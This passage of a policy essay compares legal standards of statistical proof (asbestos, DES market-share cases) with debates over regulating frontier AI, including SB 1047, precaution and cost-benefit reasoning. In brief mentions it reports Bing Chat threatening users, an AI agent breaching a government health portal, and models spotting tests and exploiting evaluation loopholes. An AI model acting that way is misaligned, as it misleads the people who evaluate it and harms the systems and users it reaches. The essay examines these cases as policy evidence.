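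If the risk rises in proportion to exposure, the probability that the factory caused Costello's disease was only 18/118, or about 15%. The probabilists' formula, with its 50% threshold for civil suits, would therefore have cleared the employer. The judges had changed what the family needed to prove, from the factory causing the disease to the factory increasing the risk of it, rather than accepting a statistic as enough to meet the usual standard.

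Ross presents the asbestos cases as ones in which bare statistics decided the outcome, but the UK Supreme Court's press summary says that epidemiological evidence, which compares rates of disease between groups, is not by itself a satisfactory basis for findings of causation. Ross acknowledges that lawyers disagree about how to read these cases, and says his moral argument doesn't depend on who is correct. That seems right, since the courts did hold employers responsible for a disease that nobody could trace to them. They did so because the alternative was to leave every victim without compensation.

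### Dividing the bill by market share

The second series of lawsuits is closer to Blue Bus. From 1941 to 1971, American companies sold a synthetic oestrogen called DES to prevent miscarriages. Some of the daughters of women who took it developed cancer at least ten or twelve years later. One of them, Judith Sindell, sued eleven drug companies, but she couldn't say which company had made the pills her mother took. About 200 companies had made DES, all from the same formula. Doctors usually prescribed it by its generic name, and pharmacists supplied whatever brand they had. The manufacturers kept no records of who took their pills. A trial court dismissed her claim.

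In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California revived Sindell's lawsuit by four votes to three. The court started from *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 case in which two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man and one of them hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose shot it was, so the court made each hunter prove that it wasn't his. But both hunters were defendants in *Summers*, whereas Sindell had sued only a few of the 200 companies, and the one that made her mother's pills might not be among them.

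The court based liability on how much of the drug each company had sold, rather than on how many companies had sold it. If Sindell sued the makers of a "substantial" share of the DES her mother might have taken, each would have to pay a share of her damages equal to its market share, unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills. One company had already escaped by showing that it didn't start making DES until after she was born. Sindell said that Eli Lilly and five or six others had made 90% of the drug.

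Justice Richardson, dissenting, objected that a company might have to pay even though it was "much more likely than not" that its pills had nothing to do with the plaintiff's cancer. He also thought that shifting the burden of proof guaranteed that plaintiffs would win on causation, because the companies were no more able to disprove it than Sindell was to prove it. The majority answered that each company would end up paying for roughly the harm its own pills had done. A company with a tenth of the market that faces a thousand successful claims pays a tenth of each, which is equivalent to paying a hundred in full. Richardson's objection is correct for each lawsuit even though the majority is right about the total, so they disagree over whether justice has to be done case by case.

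Market-share liability is also fairer than the ordinary civil standard would be in a case like Blue Bus. With a 50% threshold, the company that runs 80% of the buses pays for every untraceable accident, and its smaller rival pays for none.

Ross wants to extend the DES rule, which divides damages by market share, to the Blue Bus case. Suppose the Blue Bus Company has 65% of the buses, the Red Bus Company has 35%, and the pedestrian's injuries come to £100,000. If the court dismisses the case, the pedestrian bears the whole loss. If it divides the bill by market share, an innocent company pays at most £65,000. For a single accident, making the Blue Bus Company pay everything would put less on the wrong company on average, £35,000 compared with £45,500 under the split. The best reason for splitting the bill is therefore that the mistakes cancel out over many accidents. Ross adds that a bus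 company can usually bear or insure against the loss more easily than a pedestrian can.

Ross also thinks the usual intuition about Blue Bus is weaker than it looks. In a variation he calls Monopoly Bus, one company runs the only regular service on the road, and camera records show that private owners have just one in 10,000 of the buses that pass through. This is much like Betty Smith's case, except that the buses have been counted. The evidence is still purely statistical, yet Ross feels no reluctance about holding the company liable. An experiment published in 1996 found that mock jurors' reluctance also largely disappeared when the probability reached 99.9%. *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* responds to the objection that relying on statistics fails to treat people as individuals. The defendant in Blue Bus is a company, possibly a very large one, and it isn't obvious that anybody owes a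 company that kind of respect. The same could be said of a frontier developer.

### What would already be settled against an AI developer

Statistics were needed to establish less in the asbestos and DES cases than in Blue Bus, and the difference matters a great deal for AI. Every asbestos employer that had to pay had breached its duty to the victim. Every DES company had sold the drug that caused the cancers, and Sindell, who had only alleged negligence when the court ruled, would still have had to prove it at trial. The statistics were needed only to settle whose asbestos or pills had done the damage. In Blue Bus, only one driver was careless, so the market share has to be evidence of both who caused the accident and who was at fault.

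Ross offers two principles to deal with this. First, potential wrongdoers can fairly share the cost of an untraceable harm if they have similar safety standards, since it is then largely luck whose bus hits somebody. Second, a company responsible for the lack of evidence should bear more of the cost. For example, a bus company that chooses not to fit trackers to its buses has less right to complain that nobody knows where they were. The second principle seems stronger, because two bus companies with similar standards may both be careful, in which case neither has done anything comparable to leaving workers covered in asbestos dust.

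Suppose criminals use an AI model to write software that shuts down a hospital's computers, and investigators can tell that the model came from one of four developers, but not which. The hospital could show harm, but it would also have to show that developers owe a duty of care to people their customers attack, and that these developers breached it. If all four had released their models without a safety test that any reasonable developer would have run, the case would be quite like DES, and statistics could help divide the damages. If only one had skipped the test, the case would be more like Blue Bus.

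Even in the first version, market share might be a poor guide. The Supreme Court of California relied on the companies having all made DES from an identical formula, which made their pills equally dangerous. AI models are not interchangeable in this way. A developer with 40% of the users and unusually good safeguards may be responsible for far less than 40% of the malicious software. Under Ross's version of the rule, it could reduce its share by presenting evidence of those safeguards. It would also be in a better position than the drug companies if it had kept records of what its model produced, but in a worse one if it had deliberately avoided doing so.

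A regulator that acts before anything has gone wrong has a much weaker case for relying on statistics. It is using general evidence to show that the model is dangerous in the first place, rather as if Sindell had used Eli Lilly's market share to prove that DES causes cancer. No hospital has been injured yet and no duty has been breached, so the first feature of an epistemic gap, that somebody has wrongfully caused harm, is missing. The third may be missing too, because the regulator can often order tests of the model, whereas no test could have shown what Sindell's mother had swallowed.

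Part of Ross's argument does carry over. If nobody can get case-specific evidence about a kind of danger, perhaps because the model doesn't exist yet or because the available tests can't detect the danger, then a rule that demands such evidence always favours the developer. Anybody who defends the rule has to consider the people the model might harm, as well as the burden the rule spares developers of safe models. But Lord Bingham was weighing a possible injustice to an employer against the certain harm to a dying worker. Before an accident, the harm on both sides is only possible, and the weight each deserves depends partly on how a regulator should compare the benefits and drawbacks of acting.

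Legislators also have choices that the judges didn't. One objection to Ross is that the state should compensate people whose injuries nobody can trace, so that no court has to blame a company using statistics alone. Ross doubts that taxpayers should pay for corporate negligence and suggests that an industry fund might be easier to defend, but his main reply is that a court can't set up either one and has to decide the case in front of it, which somebody will lose. A legislature could make AI developers pay into such a fund, or require them to keep records that would show whose model was responsible.

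## The demand for evidence of danger before restricting AI developers

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have put legal duties on developers because of what the largest AI models might be able to do. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping somebody create a new pathogen or shut down a power grid. If a model had that ability, its developer would have had to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) supported the bill, calling it the "bare minimum" and pointing out that it had no licensing regime.

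Opponents thought the evidence didn't justify even this much. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, that August. In her letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she said there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons resulting from advanced models, but "ample evidence" of discrimination and misinformation. She also objected that nobody had developed the standard tests developers would need to confirm that a system could cause such a disaster. She feared that developers would stop releasing models for anyone to download if they could be liable for what other people did with them. She later told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill had "very little public safety benefit", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's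 AI bill* (2024).

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, but for somewhat different reasons. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He said a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, while the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large one. He wanted the law to consider whether a system makes critical decisions, uses sensitive data or operates in a high-risk setting, and to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Senator Scott Wiener's office responded that the companies themselves acknowledge the risks, and rejected any suggestion that the bill had no empirical basis.

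Newsom objected more to the reference class than to the use of general evidence. A rule for AI systems in high-risk settings would still cover harmless systems used in those settings. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires the largest frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. That law also identifies frontier models by the amount of computation used in training. He seems to have found a computation threshold easier to accept when the main duty was to disclose information.

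### Evidence about the harm and evidence about the model

Someone who asks for "evidence of danger" may want evidence that AI models can cause a given harm at all, or evidence that a particular developer's model would cause it. Lofgren asked for both in one letter when she said that there was little evidence of mass casualties and that developers had no reliable way to test their own systems.

General evidence can show whether the harm is real. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) mentions a 1954 American Cancer Society study that found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. From 1966, American law made companies print a health warning on cigarette packs, whether or not their own brand had been studied separately.

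Only the demand for evidence about the particular model resembles the lawyers' demand for individualized evidence. In Gatecrasher, everyone agrees that some people got in without paying, and the question is whether John did. In the SB 1047 debate, much of the doubt was about whether any model would ever do what the bill's supporters feared. A critic who thinks the base rate might be zero can oppose the bill without objecting to bare statistics.

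Evidence that a harm is real often doesn't show which developers' models could cause it. If terrorists used one company's model to make a pathogen, nobody could dismiss the harm as hypothetical, but a rival's model might have safeguards that would have stopped them. Conversely, a test might show that a particular model gives accurate instructions for making a pathogen without showing that an amateur could follow them in a laboratory.

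Lofgren's point about missing tests can also support the opposite conclusion, because Ross's complaint about courts that demand evidence nobody can obtain applies here too. Waiting for better tests might still be right, but someone would have to develop them.

### What a model adds to existing dangers

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has made lack of evidence his main objection to AI regulation. In a statement to a Senate forum, *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era* (2023), he complained that people predict the end of humanity with "minimal or no data". In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), he proposed that governments keep to current rules until they understand the "marginal risks" of AI compared with existing computer systems. He has an obvious stake in the debate, which he admitted at a conference that Fortune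 (2024) covered: "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?"

It is sensible to judge an AI model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what people could already do without it. Suppose a hundred amateurs try to carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure using only textbooks and a search engine, and five succeed. Another hundred, equally skilled, also have an AI model, and eight succeed. The model's marginal risk is the three extra successes. A regulator who counted all eight would also be blaming the model for the five expected without it.

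Casado's definition of marginal risk is more demanding than that of the academics whose work he cites, who mean the additional risk compared with existing technologies. He defines it as a new *class* of risk that requires a "paradigmatic shift" in policy, and gives the example of internet worms, programs that spread from computer to computer. On his definition, a model that doubled the number of successful amateurs might pose no marginal risk, because amateurs with dangerous ambitions are nothing new. It is much harder to show that a risk is new in kind than to show that it has increased.

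A new model's marginal risk also depends on the baseline regulators choose. The risk may be large compared with a search engine but small compared with last year's models, which anybody can already use. A series of models could together add a great deal of risk without any one of them adding enough to justify a rule.

Casado also relies on general evidence. He says that many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, yet much more powerful models had since been used for years with little effect on security. He is making a base-rate argument for safety, that the next model will probably be harmless because earlier ones were. Like a base-rate argument for danger, it is weaker if the next model can do things earlier ones couldn't.

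By January 2026 he was relying more on a different argument. On his firm a16z's podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, he and two colleagues said that lawmakers should regulate how people use AI rather than how companies develop it. One reason they gave was that nobody has a stable definition of AI, so any law about development will have loopholes. This objection would apply even if there were excellent evidence of danger.

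### Stronger evidence for heavier measures

Five days before Newsom's veto, seventeen researchers published a more moderate proposal, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They wrote that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They thought that, in the meantime, transparency requirements would help researchers analyse the risks and a registry of capable models might be useful. They also wanted an early warning system that combined laboratory tests with reports of real misuse, and proposed a blueprint matching possible discoveries, such as a model with a specific dangerous ability, to policies governments could adopt in response.

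Under the legal probabilists' formula, a ban requires better evidence than a reporting duty only if reporting does more good relative to the burden it imposes. Suppose that prohibiting a safe model would be as bad as failing to prohibit a dangerous one. The threshold for prohibition is then a 50% probability that the model is dangerous. If a reporting duty burdened a safe developer only a hundredth as much, but also prevented only a hundredth as much harm, the ratio between the two mistakes would be the same, and so would the threshold. Reporting plausibly does more good for its burden than prohibition does, because reports can help the government decide whether it needs a prohibition at all.

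Bommasani and colleagues didn't say what makes a policy "highly committal" or how much evidence such a policy should require. Their proposal would not have settled the argument over SB 1047, which required tests but also attached consequences to them, so a supporter could call the bill a moderate response to moderate evidence and an opponent could call it premature.

An article in Transformer, a publication about AI policy, sets out a more specific version. Governments, companies and experts would agree in advance on "tripwires", specific abilities that would trigger restrictions. For example, if a model could give useful advice to a terrorist, its developer could release it only if a determined person would reliably fail to extract that advice. The restriction would then depend on case-specific evidence, at least about what the model can do. But if testing is voluntary, a developer can avoid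 the restriction by not looking for the dangerous ability, so the proposal works best alongside a duty to test models before anybody knows which are dangerous.

After the veto, Newsom asked three academic leaders, one of whom had helped write the September proposal, for advice on regulating AI. The resulting California report of June 2025 doesn't support or oppose any particular law. It keeps the emphasis on marginal risk but is much more explicit that evidence needn't consist of harm that has already happened. It points out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive damage. The report accepts simulations, theoretical predictions and comparisons with other industries as evidence, all of which are general unless they concern a particular model.

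Bommasani, Singer and colleagues also thought the evidence had changed since the veto. OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. These findings were case-specific and came from the developers' own tests. They partly answered Lofgren's complaint, though they concerned what models could do, not casualties. The group partly agreed with Newsom on thresholds. They advised against using computation alone, but thought it could serve as a simple first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look.

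### Protecting the targets instead

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that restricting developers is the best response, even if the danger is real. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue for "resilience", which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They contrast it with "nonproliferation", which tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI, for instance through licences or a ban on downloadable models.

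Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing to illustrate the limits of safeguards built into a model. A criminal asks a model to write a persuasive email and sends it to a company's employees to trick them into revealing their passwords. The model can't distinguish a request for a fraudulent email from one for a marketing email, so a safeguard in the model will either block honest users or let the criminal through. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work better, and they work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. To prevent biological attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor would similarly rely on controls over dangerous materials and equipment. They argue that a restriction on developers fails completely once somebody leaks a model or finds a cheaper way to train one.

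They also object on political grounds that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they think estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are such beliefs. This objection resembles the gatecrasher's complaint because both concern what the government owes the people it restricts, rather than how many mistakes it makes. But better general evidence could answer this objection by settling the controversy, whereas John's complaint would remain even if everybody agreed on the 99%.

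The Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026, argues that an intervention needs a stronger justification if it is based on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process. The paper accepts that precaution is sometimes warranted, and it treats export controls on computer chips as a modest intervention and voluntary testing before release as a relatively mild one. But it estimates that restrictions could keep dangerous abilities out of general circulation for a few months at most, because downloadable models catch up so quickly.

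Resilience avoids burdening harmless developers, but it still relies on general evidence. A hospital that improves its security because AI is making attacks easier is acting on a fact about AI models as a class. Somebody also has to pay for resilience, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have a poor record of investing in such protection. Resilience is of little use against a harm too large to recover from, and they concede that one of their measures, encouraging the open release of models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They consider this danger speculative, so the choice between resilience and restriction still depends partly on how likely the worst outcomes are.

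Their essay and Casado's podcast came out before the public learned of several incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. LawAI discusses one involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, another in May 2026 involving RubyGems, and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. It treats the last two as examples of the risk that serious incidents go unreported.

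Kapoor and Narayanan's objection to burdening companies for what malicious customers do doesn't apply to the Australian breach, because the agent was OpenAI's own. They could still say that the best remedy is a more secure portal, and Casado could say that people were breaking into government websites long before AI. The breach was also far less serious than the mass casualties that Lofgren doubted, and it is stronger evidence about OpenAI than about other developers. But it shows that an AI agent can break into a government system, and a government that waits for evidence of such incidents depends on somebody reporting them.

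### How a demand for evidence can prevent people from finding it

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make this problem of missing information central to their reply, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argue that the available evidence gives a distorted picture, so a government that insists on a high standard of evidence will systematically neglect some risks. They don't dispute that governments should use evidence.

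One reason evidence of danger may be lacking is that companies choose what to reveal. Bing Chat, a chatbot Microsoft launched in 2023, sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report explaining the cause, which could have helped other researchers. Some harms are also hard to measure. Subtle bias in the way a chatbot describes an ethnic group, for example, is much harder to detect than an insult. And a disaster that has never happened leaves no record. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think those successes encouraged engineers to neglect warnings.

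They also argue that industries have often demanded more evidence to delay regulation. They present three unattributed quotations and invite readers to guess the sources. The quotations come from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change, and Lofgren's side of the SB 1047 debate. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who came to regret his part in the company's campaign: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". They complain that five of the seventeen authors of the 2024 proposal had industry affiliations that the original article didn't disclose.

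The similar quotations show that a possibly good argument about AI can be worded like a bad one about tobacco. By the 1965 testimony, strong evidence already showed that smoking caused cancer, and the US Surgeon General had said so the year before. Tobacco companies had confirmed the danger in their own research and hidden it. The tobacco case therefore strongly supports requiring companies to disclose what they know, but it gives weaker support for government restrictions on a product that nobody has good evidence against.

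Casper and colleagues also choose their cases from debates in which the alarm proved justified. Kapoor and Narayanan give examples of alarms that proved unjustified, such as the American government's restrictions on exporting encryption software. The government feared that criminals would use the software, but it later gave up most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Finding out how often early warnings are right would require counting the false alarms as well.

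### What a lack of evidence can justify

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit *what* developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit *how* they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

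Casper and colleagues list fifteen measures, nearly all of which would produce information. Developers would have to register their largest models, assess the risks, let independent experts do the same, and report serious incidents. Governments would set up research institutes and protect whistleblowers. Casper and colleagues accept computation or cost as a trigger for these measures because the worst result of including the wrong company is unnecessary paperwork. That probably underestimates the burden of outside risk assessments, which take time and money. They reply that the biggest developers have already promised to do much of this, but a new competitor may not have.

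These duties could change developers' behaviour without directly restricting it. Companies now have a reason not to write down what they know about a danger, because a court may later use the document against them. If every developer had to record the dangers it knew about, and courts could compare one developer's precautions with another's, a careless company would be easier to identify. Courts would also have case-specific evidence that wouldn't otherwise exist.

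So the argument supports disclosure and testing, but little more. Microsoft's silence about Bing Chat is a good reason to require incident reports, but it doesn't make Microsoft's next model more likely to be dangerous. Biased evidence makes a clean record less reassuring than it looks, but it isn't evidence of danger. If a developer could easily test its model and refused, however, the refusal might itself be suspicious.

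A rule requiring approval before release is hard to classify as either process or substance. It regulates process because the developer has to run tests and submit the results, but it also limits what the developer can do, because it can't release the model until a regulator is satisfied. An argument based only on the value of information would justify requiring the tests, and perhaps a short delay to read the results, but not keeping the model off the market indefinitely because the results were inconclusive.

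SB 1047 only partly met the demand for evidence of danger. Its testing duty applied to a whole class of expensive models and would have produced evidence, so it is the sort of rule that Casper and colleagues think ignorance supports. The duty to take precautions against a dangerous ability applied only after a developer had found one, which is close to what people who want case-specific evidence ask for. Other parts of the bill went further than Casper and colleagues propose. For example, developers would have had to be able to shut down the models in their possession, whereas Casper and colleagues would only require developers to document whether they have a shutdown procedure.

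People disagree less about gathering evidence than the argument over SB 1047 suggests. Lofgren supported the bill's protections for whistleblowers. Narayanan, who also signed the 2024 proposal, agrees with Kapoor that transparency requirements and incident reporting would be worthwhile however AI develops. None of them thinks the government needs to show that a particular model is dangerous before it can ask the developer for information.

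## The precautionary case for acting on general evidence

A government that wants to do more than collect information has to decide how great a danger must be before a restriction is worth its cost. In the United States, cost-benefit analysis has been central to such decisions since 1981, according to Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022). In its simplest form, a restriction passes the test when

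*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*.

Here *p* is the probability of the harm if the government does nothing, *L* is the size of the loss, *e* is the share of the expected loss that the restriction would prevent, and *C* is the cost of the restriction, including any lost benefits. Like the legal probabilists' formula, this one takes *p* as given, so anyone who relies on cost-benefit analysis has no reason in principle to reject general evidence.

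Suppose a new AI model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would cost $100 billion. (All the numbers here are illustrative.) Compulsory testing would cost $50 million and avert a fifth of the expected loss. A ban would cost $5 billion, mostly in lost benefits, and avert only four-fifths of the expected loss, because somebody else might release a similar model. Testing is then worth 0.01 × 0.2 × $100 billion, or $200 million, which is four times its cost. The ban is worth $800 million, less than a sixth of its cost. So a 1% risk, which would fall far short of proof in any court, can justify compulsory testing without justifying a ban.

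Testing is better than doing nothing if *p* is above 0.25%, and the ban is better than doing nothing if *p* is above 6.25%. But the formula doesn't compare the two measures with each other. At 7%, the ban has a net benefit of $600 million, while testing has a net benefit of $1.35 billion. The ban is the best choice only when *p* is above 8.25%.

### When nobody knows the probability

The example assumes that somebody knows *p*. In 1921, the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes each distinguished risk, where we can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where we can't (discussed in Cass Sunstein's *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*). Surveys of AI researchers don't remove the uncertainty. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, cites one in which a majority put the chance of human extinction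 or something equivalent at 10% or more. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, cites a median of 5%.

Tokson thinks experts can do better than guess by separately estimating how likely it is that somebody will build AI far more capable than people, that its goals will conflict with ours, and that we will die out as a result, then multiplying the three numbers. Each step has some precedent. For the last one, he points to invasive species that have wiped out native ones. This is a sensible way to organise a guess, as long as each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened. But multiplying the estimates also multiplies their errors. If an expert's estimates are 50%, 20% and 10%, the combined risk is 1%. If each estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the combined risk could be anything from 0.125% to 8%.

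Now suppose that *p* in the example could be anywhere from 0.01% to 10%.

| Probability of disaster | Expected loss averted by testing (cost $50 million) | Expected loss averted by a ban (cost $5 billion) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $2 million | $8 million | Do nothing |
| 1% | $200 million | $800 million | Test |
| 10% | $2 billion | $8 billion | Ban |

The formula can now support any of the three policies, depending on which value the regulator picks. Supporters of precaution think that when the possible loss is very large, the regulator should not wait for researchers to narrow the range of values.

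### Weak and strong precaution

Under the weak precautionary principle, uncertainty does not excuse inaction. The principle's best-known version comes from the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992. The declaration says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments must not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures".

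The strong precautionary principle forbids an activity until somebody shows it is safe. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, quote an example from the UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature: where people don't fully understand the potential harm, "the activities should not proceed". Many other versions fall between the strong and weak principles.

Under the weak principle, the regulator in the example can't justify doing nothing merely because *p* might be anything from 0.01% to 10%, but the principle doesn't settle whether to test the model or ban it. Sunstein has called weak versions trivial because everybody already accepts them. But Casado's complaint about the lack of data comes close to treating uncertainty as a reason not to regulate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* also describes many cases, including asbestos, in which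 governments delayed because nobody had yet proved a link between a product and a harm.

Under the strong principle, the developer can't release the model yet. Suppose "safe" means that *p* is below 0.25%, the point below which even testing isn't worthwhile. The developer would have to show this even though experts' estimates of *p* differ by more than a factor of a thousand. Until the science improves, the strong principle comes close to banning every model in the class, including the harmless ones.

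### Choosing the best worst case

Tokson thinks governments should make decisions about AI using maximin, a rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without using any probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor object to restrictions based on controversial beliefs. Tokson replies that governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities. He argues that a regulation is justified, and better than waiting, if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe. He calls SB 1047 a small step in the right direction.

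Maximin is a bad rule for most decisions. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option gives you either 7 or 6 and another gives you either 15 or 5. Maximin requires choosing the first because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5, even if the 15 is almost certain. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts the rule to cases where nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities, the people deciding care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, the other options could have unacceptable results, and the outcomes are realistic. His everyday example is buying insurance.

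People probably care a good deal about what they might gain from AI, which could include cures for major diseases. The Living Library's *Knightian Uncertainty* summarises Sunstein's argument that maximin runs into serious problems if avoiding the worst case also means giving up large benefits or potential "miracles". Bengio replies that it may be worth finding a cure for cancer a bit later if researchers use the time to learn how to control AI. His reply supports a delay better than a permanent ban, and even with a delay, some people would die whom an earlier cure would have saved.

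Maximin also doesn't support the kind of law Tokson wants. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a lake that may be dying. Adding a chemical might save it but would harm the animals that drink there. The worst case is a dead lake if we do nothing, and a dead lake and sick animals if we add the chemical, so someone following maximin would leave the lake alone.

Testing an AI model is like adding the chemical if it makes the disaster less likely without ruling it out. In the numerical example, the worst case is a loss of $100 billion if the government does nothing, $100.05 billion if it tests the model, and $105 billion if it bans the model but a rival causes the disaster anyway. A government following maximin would therefore do nothing. If the ban were certain to prevent the disaster, its worst case would be $5 billion and the government would choose the ban. It wouldn't choose testing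 in either version. SB 1047 would at most have made a catastrophe less likely, so Tokson needs a rule that counts a lower probability of catastrophe as a benefit.

One candidate is minimax regret. For each possible value of *p*, you work out how much worse each option is than the best one, and then choose the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Doing nothing could be $3 billion worse than the best option (if *p* is 10%), and the ban could be almost $5 billion worse (if *p* is 0.01%). Testing is never more than $1.05 billion worse, so you would choose testing. Economists who favour this rule like that it gives some weight to lost benefits. Hansson objects that real precaution means avoiding the worst case. The result also depends on the upper limit of the range, because if *p* could be as high as 17%, you would choose the ban.

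### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the choice between acting and waiting as an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but researchers need time to collect evidence about their effects. A government that acts early may entrench a rule that doesn't work or does harm, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to a serious danger. More than a hundred experts contributed to the report, including Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor, who hold quite different views on how much evidence regulation needs. The report makes no policy recommendations, and the dilemma on its own gives no reason to prefer acting to waiting.

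The dilemma is worse for some dangers than for others. Bengio and colleagues found robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media, but for dangers that may come from future models, they had to rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. Waiting may not improve this evidence as much as one would hope. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

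A better reason for acting early is that some mistakes are harder to undo than others. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that if you expect to learn more later, you should give extra weight to options you can reverse. For example, a country that leaves a rainforest standing can still clear it next year, but it can't undo the clearing. Similarly, a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, whereas a government that delays a release for three months can still allow it afterwards. This argument holds even if nobody is especially averse to risk. But bad laws can be hard to repeal, so the argument supports rules that expire unless renewed.

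It also favours testing over a permanent ban. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a controlled trial, then use the trial results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. They find that simply taxing developers for the harm they are likely to cause would work less well, because people disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what developers expect. In the numerical example, testing would be worth more than $200 million if the results also narrowed the range for *p*. It would be worth less if the model behaved well only because it recognised the test.

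Some companies already take precautions under uncertainty. Anthropic added extra safeguards for Claude Opus 4, and Bengio and colleagues report that several developers did the same in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. These developers had evidence about their own models but still had to decide what to do without knowing how dangerous the models were.

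### An obligation to regulate

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges governments to address the risk of human extinction from AI, whereas most arguments for precaution try to show that governments are allowed to regulate it. They begin with the precautionary principle, which appears in many environmental treaties and has spread to public health. They conclude that it is now a general principle of international law and that it applies to AI.

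Druzin and colleagues also appeal to the right to life. Human rights treaties require states to protect people from threats to their lives, including threats from private companies. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors one of the main treaties, says this duty covers "reasonably foreseeable threats", even if nobody dies. Druzin and colleagues think a state can therefore breach its duty by letting companies develop dangerous AI without adequate rules. They leave open what form those rules should take, though courts have required states to license and supervise other dangerous activities.

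The argument is weakest where it moves from the environment to AI. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that some lawyers think the precautionary principle applies only to environmental harm, and that its status as general international law is disputed. The Human Rights Committee's explicit endorsement of precaution also concerns environmental threats. Even if the obligation exists, it may not require much. The Rio Declaration refers to "cost-effective" measures, meaning the cheapest way to achieve a given level of protection, but it doesn't set that level, so a state could perhaps meet the obligation by requiring tests.

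### When the restriction is dangerous too

Sunstein's best-known objection is that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing. A government that must prevent every possible risk to health or safety can't allow a new technology, but it can't forbid it either, because people may suffer without it. AI provides plenty of examples. Bengio and colleagues mention a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. A criminal could use such a system to break into a hospital's computers, but the hospital could also use it to find the weaknesses first, so a ban might prevent the attack or make it easier. Some people also fear that if democracies slow down, China will gain a decisive military advantage. Bengio takes this fear seriously and calls the situation a "tragic dilemma", though he adds that an uncontrolled AI would threaten both sides.

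A cost-benefit analyst can include these dangers in *C*. Suppose the ban would increase the chance of a different $100 billion disaster by one percentage point. *C* then rises from $5 billion to $6 billion, and *p* must exceed 7.5% rather than 6.25% for the ban to be worth its cost. Precautionary reasoning is harder to apply here, because the second probability may be as uncertain as the first. If releasing the model and banning it could lead to equally terrible outcomes, maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

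The philosopher Daniel Steel's solution is to require consistency, meaning that a version of the precautionary principle must not recommend a precaution and also recommend against it. If it does, the regulator should ask for better evidence before acting or choose a different precaution. A worldwide ban on frontier AI might not meet this requirement, but compulsory testing usually would, because it is hard to describe a plausible catastrophe that results from a few weeks of tests.

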